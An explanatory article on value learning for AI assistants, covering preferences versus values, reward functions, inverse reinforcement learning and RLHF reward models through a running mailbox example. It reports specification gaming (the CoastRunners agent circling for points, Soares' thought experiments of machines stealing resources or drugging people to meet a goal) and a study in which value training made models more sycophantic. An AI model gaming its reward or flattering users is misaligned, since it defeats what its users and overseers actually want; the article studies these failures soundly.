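# How AI assistants learn human values from observation and interaction

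## What an assistant is trying to learn

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as sorting mail, booking travel or writing code. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. An assistant also needs some account of what people want, because skill at predicting text does not determine what it should do for its user. Methods that infer this from what people do, which answers they prefer and how they react to the assistant in daily use are called *value learning*. The wider aim, *value alignment*, is an AI system whose behaviour fits what people care about.

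These names use the word "value" loosely. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample leans toward preferences because it was built from four influential papers, three of them about training on human preferences or feedback. The annotators also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. Even with generous allowance for both limitations, much of the field has not specified what its systems are supposed to learn.

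### Behaviour, preference, value and welfare

Suppose an assistant with access to a woman's mailbox sees that she answers her manager's email late every night, usually within minutes. Her replies are *behaviour*, meaning what a person does, and she could have several reasons for them. She may value responsiveness and take pride in being someone her colleagues can rely on. She may be afraid of her manager, who once made a remark about people who reply slowly. Or she may do it mostly out of habit, having started during a busy month two years ago.

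The mailbox looks the same under all three readings, but each calls for different help. If she values responsiveness, the assistant should put the manager's messages at the top and have a draft waiting. If she is afraid, faster drafts make things worse, because every quick reply confirms what the manager has come to expect, and she would benefit more from help wording a message about working hours. If she answers out of habit, holding the notification until morning might be most useful.

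A *preference* is what a person would choose from a given set of options. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, though economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A preference inferred from what someone does is still called a *revealed preference*. The idea appeals to people who build learning systems because computers can log choices. But the woman who answers mail at night out of habit might well choose to leave it until morning if a friend asked her at noon. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or a judgment in its favour, all things considered. At eleven at night the woman can be disposed to reply, dislike replying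 and judge that she ought to stop.

Preferences also depend on a person's current understanding of the options (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). The frightened woman prefers answering the email tonight to a reprimand tomorrow. She doesn't believe she can leave it alone without consequences, so her choice doesn't show how she would rank that option.

A *value* is something a person cares about on reflection. It holds across situations, but the person decides how to apply it in each one. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case similar to the following. An assistant handles an academic's correspondence while the academic is away, and a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The academic has refused such requests before for the sake of consistency, so the assistant follows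 precedent and sends a polite refusal. This misjudges the academic's values, because in an emergency this severe the academic would have put care for the student above consistency and granted the extension.

The same gap appears on a smaller scale in shopping. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf, treats "vegan" as a preference because it corresponds directly to an option the agent can select on the page. Universalism, a broad concern for other people and nature, is a value. A shopper might express it by buying from a local business, choosing the eco-friendly product or picking whatever will last longest, so an agent that knows the shopper holds this value still has to work out which choice on the site would express it.

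The extra work helps the assistant make better guesses about new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that has learned only the preferences has little basis for predicting what people will want when the options change. Suppose the woman gets a new, kinder manager. She will probably keep answering at night if she did so because she values responsiveness, but she may stop within a month if she did so out of fear.

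*Welfare*, or well-being, is what is good for a person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into three families. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists tie it to people getting what they want. Objective-list theorists name goods, such as friendship or knowledge, that make a life go better whether or not the person wants them. The choice of theory matters to engineers because, on a simple desire theory, a system that satisfies a person's preferences thereby benefits that person. The philosopher Hausman, who wrote a 2012 book on how economists use the idea of preference, criticises attempts to define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, or to define preferences by choices.

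A person's values can conflict with their welfare even when they have thought hard about both. The woman may reflect at length and still decide that her project matters more than her sleep. An assistant that silenced her phone would then be serving her welfare against her values. Preferences can also conflict with welfare, though less obviously. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) takes from the economist Amartya Sen the point that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. After ten years under this manager, the woman might no longer want free evenings, so her preferences would be satisfied even though her life was worse.

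People's choices also diverge from their values in less dramatic ways when they use software. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link even though the click neither benefits them nor reflects their values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) observes that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) attributes the problem to the data, because observed choices reflect a mix of values, impulse, social pressure and addiction, and these influences can't be separated using the choices alone.

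An assistant should not necessarily aim at values or welfare alone. Gabriel finds a difficulty with each possible target. Following revealed preferences means helping people with choices that harm them. Following *informed* preferences, those a person would have if she were rational and knew the facts, requires somebody to decide how to correct the observed choices. Serving a person's interests avoids some of these problems, but stealing may be in someone's interest and that does not entitle them to do it. Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles that let people direct it within limits. The choice of target also involves a practical trade-off. There is more evidence about targets close to behaviour, but as the target moves towards welfare, the assistant depends more on somebody's theory of a good life and will more often have grounds to overrule the person it works for.

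### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

To represent this in a form a computer can calculate with, researchers rely mostly on two ideas, policies and reward functions. A *policy* specifies what a person or system does in each situation. "When the manager writes after ten, reply at once" is part of the woman's policy, and "when the manager writes after ten, prepare a draft" could be part of the assistant's. A *reward function* assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions, and researchers use it to represent what someone wants. One such function might add a point for every email answered within ten minutes, and another might do the same but subtract three points for every hour of lost sleep.

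*Reinforcement learning* connects the two. The system tries actions, receives reward, and adjusts its policy so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. Its sole objective, in the textbook account by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that Gabriel quotes, is the total reward over the long run. In the standard version the total is a plain sum. If $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken there, then a sequence of $T$ steps is worth

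$$U = R(s_1, a_1) + R(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R(s_T, a_T)$$

where $R$ is the reward function. (Reinforcement learning also has a "value function", an estimate of how much reward lies ahead from a given situation. It has no special connection to human values.)

Much of the research in later sections has two stages. First the researchers use evidence about people to estimate a reward function. Then they train the assistant to find a policy that scores well on it. Any confusion among behaviour, preference, value and welfare in the first stage carries over into the second. Training on the first of the two email scores above would favour an assistant that gets every reply out within ten minutes, while training on the second might teach it to hold back phone notifications.

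Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two limits of this format that matter in ordinary life. First, because the sum adds up separate moments, it doesn't easily capture anything that stretches over time, such as keeping a promise. If the woman told her daughter at breakfast that she would not work tonight, opening the laptop at eleven is worse than it was yesterday, but the score can reflect this only if the description of the situation at eleven includes what she said at breakfast. Second, using a single number requires a rate of exchange between sleep and responsiveness, but people sometimes face options that are good in such different ways that they neither rank one above the other nor consider them equal.

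### Why researchers turned to learning goals from people

Programmers could instead write the reward function themselves. This is easy for chess, but outside closed settings like this, hand-written goals tend to leave out much of what people care about, and a system that strongly optimises such a goal will exploit whatever was left out.

Gabriel retells a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, expecting it to race, but it went in circles collecting points and never finished the course. Omissions from a reward are harder to notice with everyday chores, because people want so many things left as they are. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes an imaginary robot waiter that earns one unit of reward for each dish it serves. The person who wrote that reward presumably also wanted the furniture intact,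 but rarely needs to think about it, and the robot doesn't take into account anything the reward omits.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most extreme version of this argument. He imagines a superintelligent machine with the goal of curing cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If waking the woman at three in the morning shortens the average reply time by one second, and the reward function doesn't include her sleep, the system earns more reward by waking her, and more again each time it makes a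 similar trade.

Adding the missing items as they come to light does not work well either. Soares considers an old proposal to have machines maximise positive human emotion, as measured from faces and voices. The easiest way to do that is to manufacture smiling puppets. If the designers require real humans, the machine drugs them. If they forbid drugs, it looks for another way to alter people's brains. Each patch blocks one method but leaves the goal unchanged. The cancer machine and the puppets are thought experiments about systems far more powerful than a mail assistant, whereas the boat example really happened. All three have the same structure, though, and so would a mail assistant that earned points for fast replies.

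Soares suggests that a machine might learn what people value indirectly, much as image recognisers learn to identify cats. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples. Russell had posed a version of this idea in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works out how to act given a reward, and the inverse problem is to work out what reward would explain the way someone acts. Much of the later work grew from this.

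Even when a machine learns its goals, people still choose whose behaviour it should study and which parts of that behaviour to leave out. Gabriel adds that people's existing choices may be mistaken. Soares worries that a machine might understand what people want and still not act on it. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. So the learning has to shape what the system does as well as what it can describe. This distinction has become more pressing as language models have improved, because a current model can fluently explain why the woman might be answering at night, but that ability alone does not determine what it will do with her mail.

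### What the assistant learns from, and where the learning goes

An assistant gets evidence about people in a few ways. A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing something, which the system can copy or treat as a clue to what the person wants. The woman's sent folder contains many demonstrations. In a *comparison*, someone picks the better of two outputs, such as two drafts of the same reply. In a rating, such as a thumbs-up, someone judges a single output. Developers collect these judgments in bulk, often from paid raters, and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge an output. Everyday use also provides what researchers call *implicit feedback*, such as when the user rewrites the draft, asks again in different words, or gives up and closes the window.

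All of this is evidence of behaviour or preference, and none of it measures value or welfare directly, though some of it comes closer than the rest, as when a person explains her reasons in a follow-up message. Training usually ignores the difference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training on comparisons, treats every judgment alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. One rater may reject a draft because it contains a lie and another because it contains too many exclamation marks, and both rejections count the same in the data.

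What the assistant learns can end up in two places. The first is the model's *weights*, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them, and a developer typically serves the same weights to all its users. If the woman's thumbs-up enters the training data, it slightly affects how the assistant treats other users, and their ratings affect how it treats her. After training, her contribution is hard to find or remove.

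The second place is *user memory*: stored notes about one person, which the assistant reads in later conversations without any change to its weights. Hegemann and colleagues describe interactive systems that "build persistent models of their users", and such notes are one way to do this. They affect only that person, and the assistant no longer reads a note once it is deleted. But the assistant can also record a guess and later treat it as fact. After watching the woman's mailbox for a month, it might write down that she *answers* her manager late at night, which is true, or that she *likes* to, which is only one of three possible readings. In the next conversation it sees only the note, and will plan her evenings around it.

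## Learning from demonstrations

Suppose a woman's sent folder contains hundreds of late replies to her manager. An assistant can learn from them in two ways. In *imitation*, it copies her policy, meaning the way she acts in each situation. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it infers the reward function behind that policy, then finds its own way to score well on that function.

### Copying the policy

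Imitation needs pairs of situations and actions. One pair from the mailbox might be a question from the manager at 10:40 p.m. and the two-line answer the woman sent four minutes later. Training adjusts a model until it predicts her actions from the situations, and the assistant then does what the model predicts.

For language models the usual form of imitation is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts along with good answers, which people or a stronger model have written, and train the model to make those answers more likely. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the words of the answer (strictly speaking tokens, which can be fragments of words), training minimises

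$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each word after seeing the prompt and the words before it. The sum is small when the model would have written nearly the same answer itself.

This formula has no term for what anybody wants, which is an advantage for many purposes. The assistant can learn the woman's greetings, her tone with clients and her habit of putting the answer in the first line without anyone having to list these as goals or explain why she does them.

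A system that imitates an expert also copies her mistakes, and it has little to go on when a situation differs from her examples. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with highway driving, where a car can't repeat an expert's path because the traffic is different each time. Language models have a similar problem when they imitate experts' written reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that their performance can be fragile once they stray from the states the demonstrations covered. For example, a model that starts a calculation with an odd first step has to continue from a point that none of the experts' examples included.

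### Inferring the reward

Abbeel and Ng point out that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the woman changes jobs and her new team uses a chat program instead of email, a policy of answering one particular manager's emails within minutes becomes useless. An assistant that has learned that she values responsiveness can still work out that it should put her colleagues' chat messages at the top.

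A reward that explains behaviour in one setting may lead to the wrong actions in another, so transfer of this kind isn't automatic. But it doesn't always require recovering the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer if the demonstrations come from several environments and the tables that record where each action leads are linearly independent across them. In practice, it helps to watch someone in several places where the same actions have different consequences.

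An inferred reward can also let a system do better than the person it learned from. If the woman wants to answer quickly but types slowly and overlooks messages, an imitator will copy both faults. A system that has inferred her reward can search for a policy that scores higher than hers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Syed and Schapire with showing in 2007 that such methods can find a policy that outperforms the human's. "Better" means better by the inferred reward, so if the inference is wrong, the system pursues the wrong goal with more skill than the person had.

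To gain these advantages, the learner needs a set of candidate rewards, a model of what each action leads to, and an assumption about how people choose. Without that assumption, it cannot infer anything from a late reply.

### How one late reply counts as evidence

The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best option. But then a single early night would rule out the hypothesis that the woman values responsiveness, even if she had only fallen asleep on the sofa. Most methods instead assume *noisy rationality*: people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that a person takes action $a$ is

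$$P(a \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V_R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, V_R(a'))}$$

where $V_R(a)$ is the value of the action under reward function $R$, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to never making a mistake.

Bayes' rule turns this into learning. The learner starts with a degree of belief in each reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that function, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

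$$P(R \mid a) \propto P(a \mid R)\, P(R)$$

An assistant might consider two hypotheses about the woman. If she values responsiveness, replying late is worth 1 to her and waiting until morning is worth 0. If she values free evenings, these values are reversed. The assistant starts by treating the hypotheses as equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. Under the responsiveness hypothesis, the probability of a late reply is $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 2.718/3.718$, or about 0.73. Under the free-evenings hypothesis, it is about 0.27.

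| Hypothesis | Chance of a late reply | Belief at the start | After one late reply | After three late replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values responsiveness | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| She values free evenings | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Each late reply multiplies the odds in favour of responsiveness by about 2.7, so three late replies raise the odds from even to about 20 to 1. Each evening she waits divides the odds by the same amount, so one late reply and one wait cancel out.

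The result depends heavily on $\beta$, an assumption about the woman that the designer usually has to supply. One late reply raises the probability to 0.95 if $\beta$ is 3, but three replies raise it only to 0.65 if $\beta$ is 0.2. The calculation also treats each evening's decision as independent, although a habit would make the tenth reply much weaker evidence than the first. Finally, it can assign probability only to the hypotheses it starts with. Fear of the manager would produce the same late replies, and adding that hypothesis to the table would not help if it predicted them equally well.

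### From perfect experts to taxi drivers

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, described all the reward functions that would make it so, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They intended the method for modelling how humans and animals learn, and for building agents that can act successfully in a particular domain. One difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero to everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

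Abbeel and Ng found a way to make progress without identifying the true reward. They described each situation by a list of *features*, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The total reward of a policy $\pi$ then depends only on its *feature expectations* $\mu(\pi)$, which are the amounts of each feature it accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. If the system's policy $\tilde{\pi}$ comes within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's policy $\pi_E$ on these totals, then

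$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde{\pi}) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every set of weights of bounded size, including the expert's own.

Their algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats it by as much as possible. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm adds this policy to its collection and looks for new weights under which the expert still beats every policy in the collection. It repeats these steps until the expert's lead is at most $\varepsilon$. A suitable mixture of the collected policies then performs nearly as well as the expert.

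In the mailbox example, the features might be minutes until a reply and hours worked after nine. An assistant that matches the woman's averages on both does as well as she does by her own standards, whichever of the two she cares about. This works well if the assistant will handle the same mailbox in the same job. It is less useful for learning values, because the assistant may still have the wrong weights for how much she cares about each feature, and it needs the right ones to know what to do once the job changes.

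There was also the problem of imperfect experts, for whom there may be no sensible reward that makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with it by giving every possible path through a task a probability:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}})}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_{\text{path}}$ counts the features along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all distributions that match the demonstrator's average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. The learner finds the weights that make the observed paths most probable.

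The formula applies noisy rationality to whole paths, which can give substantially different results from applying it one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which begin with the same turn. A model that assigns probabilities at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the path model gives each route a third.

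"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ziebart et al., 2008) tested its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The model described each route by 22 counts, including miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers together. Given the start and end of 7,403 trips it had not seen, it predicted routes that overlapped with the driver's for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% for predicting the fastest route. The drivers' choices did contain information about what they wanted besides saving time, but most of the model's accuracy could be achieved without any data about them.

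### Inverse reinforcement learning with language models

Maximum-entropy methods are still standard teaching material. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents them as a way to handle cases where no single reward clearly stands out. Self-driving research uses inferred rewards to predict trajectories and guide vehicles on roads they have not driven. Developers of ordinary assistants, by contrast, typically use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and get rewards for reinforcement learning from human comparisons or automatic checks on whether an answer is correct.

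In the past two years, researchers have tried to learn more from demonstrations, and by July 2025 there was enough of this work for a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, under standard assumptions, implicitly learns a reward for every token, which developers can extract and use for further training. If so, copying involves some inference, though rewards for individual tokens are still very different from a statement that someone values responsiveness.

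*Learning Reasoning Rewards* trained an explicit reward on experts' reasoning about mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Reinforcement learning on that reward beat supervised fine-tuning in most of the settings tested. Using the reward to choose among a model's candidate answers raised the share of correct first choices by up to 17.4 percentage points. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) did not assume that demonstrations are good. It used an existing method to look for a reward that explains why some attempts at a task rank above others. Such a reward can indicate how to do better than the best attempt in the data, but the ranking has to come from a person or another source.

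Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) make the most direct comparison with imitation in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They wanted a reward that people could inspect, so they reduced each answer to eight numbers, including its length and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a simple classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own using only these numbers. An answer received a higher reward the more likely the classifier judged it to be an expert's. They kept retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers as the model improved.

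They tested this on a small language model with 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. An AI judge compared each trained version with the original model, and the win rates below leave out ties.

| Training | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
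| Fine-tuning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With many examples, copying the demonstrations worked better than training on the inferred reward, and combining the two worked best. With few examples, training on the inferred reward worked better than copying. When Wiliński and colleagues instead trained the fine-tuned model to maximise the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, its win rate fell to 73.8%. The demonstrations therefore contained information about how to balance these qualities that the raw scores did not. In one conversation, a child asked how to use a pipe as a weapon and then how to use an animal as one. The original model went back to suggesting uses for the pipe. The fine-tuned model refused and recommended talking to a trusted adult, and the model with both kinds of training also suggested alternatives, such as writing down what was wrong.

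Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations in these experiments came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, so the classifier learned how one AI system adapts its answers for children. The experiments did not measure whether those adaptations match what parents or children want.

### Altruism in a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used human demonstrations to study something closer to a value, altruism. It tested whether an agent could learn how altruistic a cultural group is by watching its members play, and then act accordingly in a different task. The participants were 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino group to share more, based on earlier studies.

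Each participant played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a chef earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. A second chef worked in the other half of the kitchen, much further from the onions. A computer controlled this chef, but participants were not told this. The second chef signalled for help whenever it walked empty-handed past the counter between the two halves. The participant could put an onion on that counter, but this left less time to make soup.

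In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21). In the second round, participants took the disadvantaged side, and a computer-controlled partner helped half of them. When they returned to the better side for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed.

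The researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion to the other chef. The researchers then used a maximum-entropy method with a small neural network to learn a separate reward function for each group. Both functions gave a high value to having onions in one's own pot, but the one learned from Latino players gave more weight to the other chef having an onion. They also trained one agent on only the sharing traces and another on only the selfish ones. The agents trained on the two groups fell between these extremes in the expected order.

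Imitation could have reproduced each group's average behaviour in the original kitchen, so the interesting tests are whether the learned rewards transfer to new layouts. Oliveira and colleagues rearranged the kitchen in six ways, making it easier or harder to help, and applied the rewards without further training. The reward learned from Latino players favoured sharing more strongly in every layout.

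They then moved to a task with no kitchen, in which an agent with a small balance and a regular salary decided at each of 100 steps whether to keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had unpredictable expenses, and running out of money carried a penalty. The researchers carried over two numbers from each group's reward function. Having the resource oneself was worth 1 for both groups, while the other agent having it was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The agent using the 0.27 value donated more often.

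This last result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers decided that "other agent has onion" corresponds to "other agent has the resource", which is the hard part of applying a value in a new setting. Given that link, an agent that put more than three times as much weight on the other's having money could be expected to give more. No humans played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ there in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also mention the anthropologist Lee Cronk's finding that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when it was framed as a local gift-giving tradition.

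The numbers may not measure a cultural value even inside the kitchen. Gender affected sharing about twice as much as cultural group did, with men sharing more, and 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the agents learned from the unadjusted traces, so some of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect the makeup of each sample. Participants also gave up almost nothing by sharing, since they received a flat payment however many soups they delivered, and the researchers did not ask them why they shared. If 60 seconds with a helpful partner can double someone's generosity, a weight learned from one round describes how people acted in that round at least as much as what they care about.

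The game does show that the method can detect a modest difference in behaviour and express it as a weight that people can read and check. This is useful because a designer can dispute a weight such as "other agent has onion: 0.27", which isn't possible with a network that simply copies moves.

### Learning how much someone cares about each value

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of named values, whereas Oliveira and colleagues had to interpret their learned weights as altruism after the fact. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn what each value means in practice from experts, who compare pairs of action sequences and say how much better one serves a given value. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how heavily a particular person weighs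 each value.

Their example of a driver choosing between two routes shows why the weights are hard to infer from behaviour. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because it is short but congested. The highway scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the highway, because its total is −5.4 and the centre's is −5.6. Since the highway is slower, a casual observer would probably conclude that she cares more about sustainability than speed, although she cares more about speed.

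The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In one scenario, a firefighter weighed professionalism against saving as many lives as possible at any risk. The method recovered the weights, typically to within a few thousandths. In the other scenario, drivers crossed part of the Shanghai road network and weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies chose the same routes as the original ones, apart from ties, but some of the weights were clearly wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

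This happened because fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort behaves just like one who also cares a little about the environment. When the researchers used the learned reward to compare random pairs of trips, the results still matched this driver's true preferences 95% of the time.

These conditions were favourable because the learner had the agents' complete policies instead of a limited sample of trips, the agents chose purely according to their values, and everyone agreed on what each value meant. Appointments and moods also affect real drivers' choices, and drivers may not mean the same thing by "comfort". Even under the favourable conditions, an assistant could match this driver's routes perfectly and still wrongly infer that she cares about sustainability. She would have no reason to notice until she moved to a city where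 the fastest roads burn the most fuel and the assistant began sending her on slower routes.

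## Learning from comparisons and ratings

To learn from demonstrations, an assistant needs someone who can do the task. But people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce themselves. For example, a woman who can't write a tactful message to her manager about working hours can still tell which of two drafts is more tactful. Comparisons let an assistant learn from that judgment.

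The modern method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained behaviours that nobody could easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot with a very non-human body. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. A network learned a reward function from these choices, while the agent trained on that reward and produced new clips to compare. The backflip took about an hour of feedback. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

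Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same idea to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that followed general instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their procedure became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From choices to scores

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The researchers used these answers for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, which produced a starting model. They then collected four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Ranking takes less effort than comparing answers pair by pair, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

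The next step was to fit a reward model. The researchers took a language model, removed the final layer that chooses the next word, and trained it to output a single number for each answer. To connect these numbers to the contractors' choices, they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

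$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,A))}{\exp(r(x,A)) + \exp(r(x,B))} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. This is noisy rationality again, with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, it minimises the average over all pairs of

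$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose 100 raters compare two drafts of an email and 75 prefer draft A. If the reward model gives both drafts the same score, it predicts an even split, and the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 3, it predicts that 95% of raters will choose A. The loss is then 0.80, because the 25 raters who chose B add a large penalty for such a confident prediction. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the prediction matches the vote, which requires a score gap of $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

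Even this number depends on an assumption about the raters. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. In the email example, that would mean ten random votes, five for each draft. Of the other 90 raters, 70 chose A, so the gap rises to $\ln(70/20)$, or about 1.25.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predictions. A score of 4 for an email and 2 for some medical advice therefore doesn't mean that the email was better or mattered more.

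### What the scores leave out

The gap of 1.1 summarises a vote that very different groups of raters could produce. Every rater might lean slightly towards draft A and choose it three times out of four, or three-quarters of the raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B.

The gap also doesn't measure how much the choice mattered to anyone. Suppose the woman agrees to do a task tonight in draft A and offers to do it in the morning in draft B. Three raters choose A because it sounds friendlier, but hardly care. The fourth once had a manager like this one, and thinks the woman will lose her evenings for a year if she sends draft A. The reward model still learns to score A 1.1 higher. Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer the winner, but a rater's answer is still a judgment about somebody else's email. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had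 only the prompt from which to guess what users wanted. They describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

Comparisons usually don't record reasons either. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the values expressed in each answer in four public comparison datasets. In 31,483 pairs, exactly one of the two answers expressed honesty, and that answer won only 45% of the time. The figure for empathy was 47%. The answers also differed in other ways, and the data don't show which difference led to each choice, so these results don't establish that the judges disliked honesty. The value labels are also rough. When people checked samples, they agreed with the honesty label 84% of the time but with the empathy label only 38% of the time.

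Each pair of answers expresses several values at once, so training a model on one value can also affect others. Arora and colleagues trained models to prefer whichever answer expressed a chosen value, and repeated this for fifteen values. The models also changed how often they expressed other values, and training on any of the fifteen made them more validating and sycophantic.

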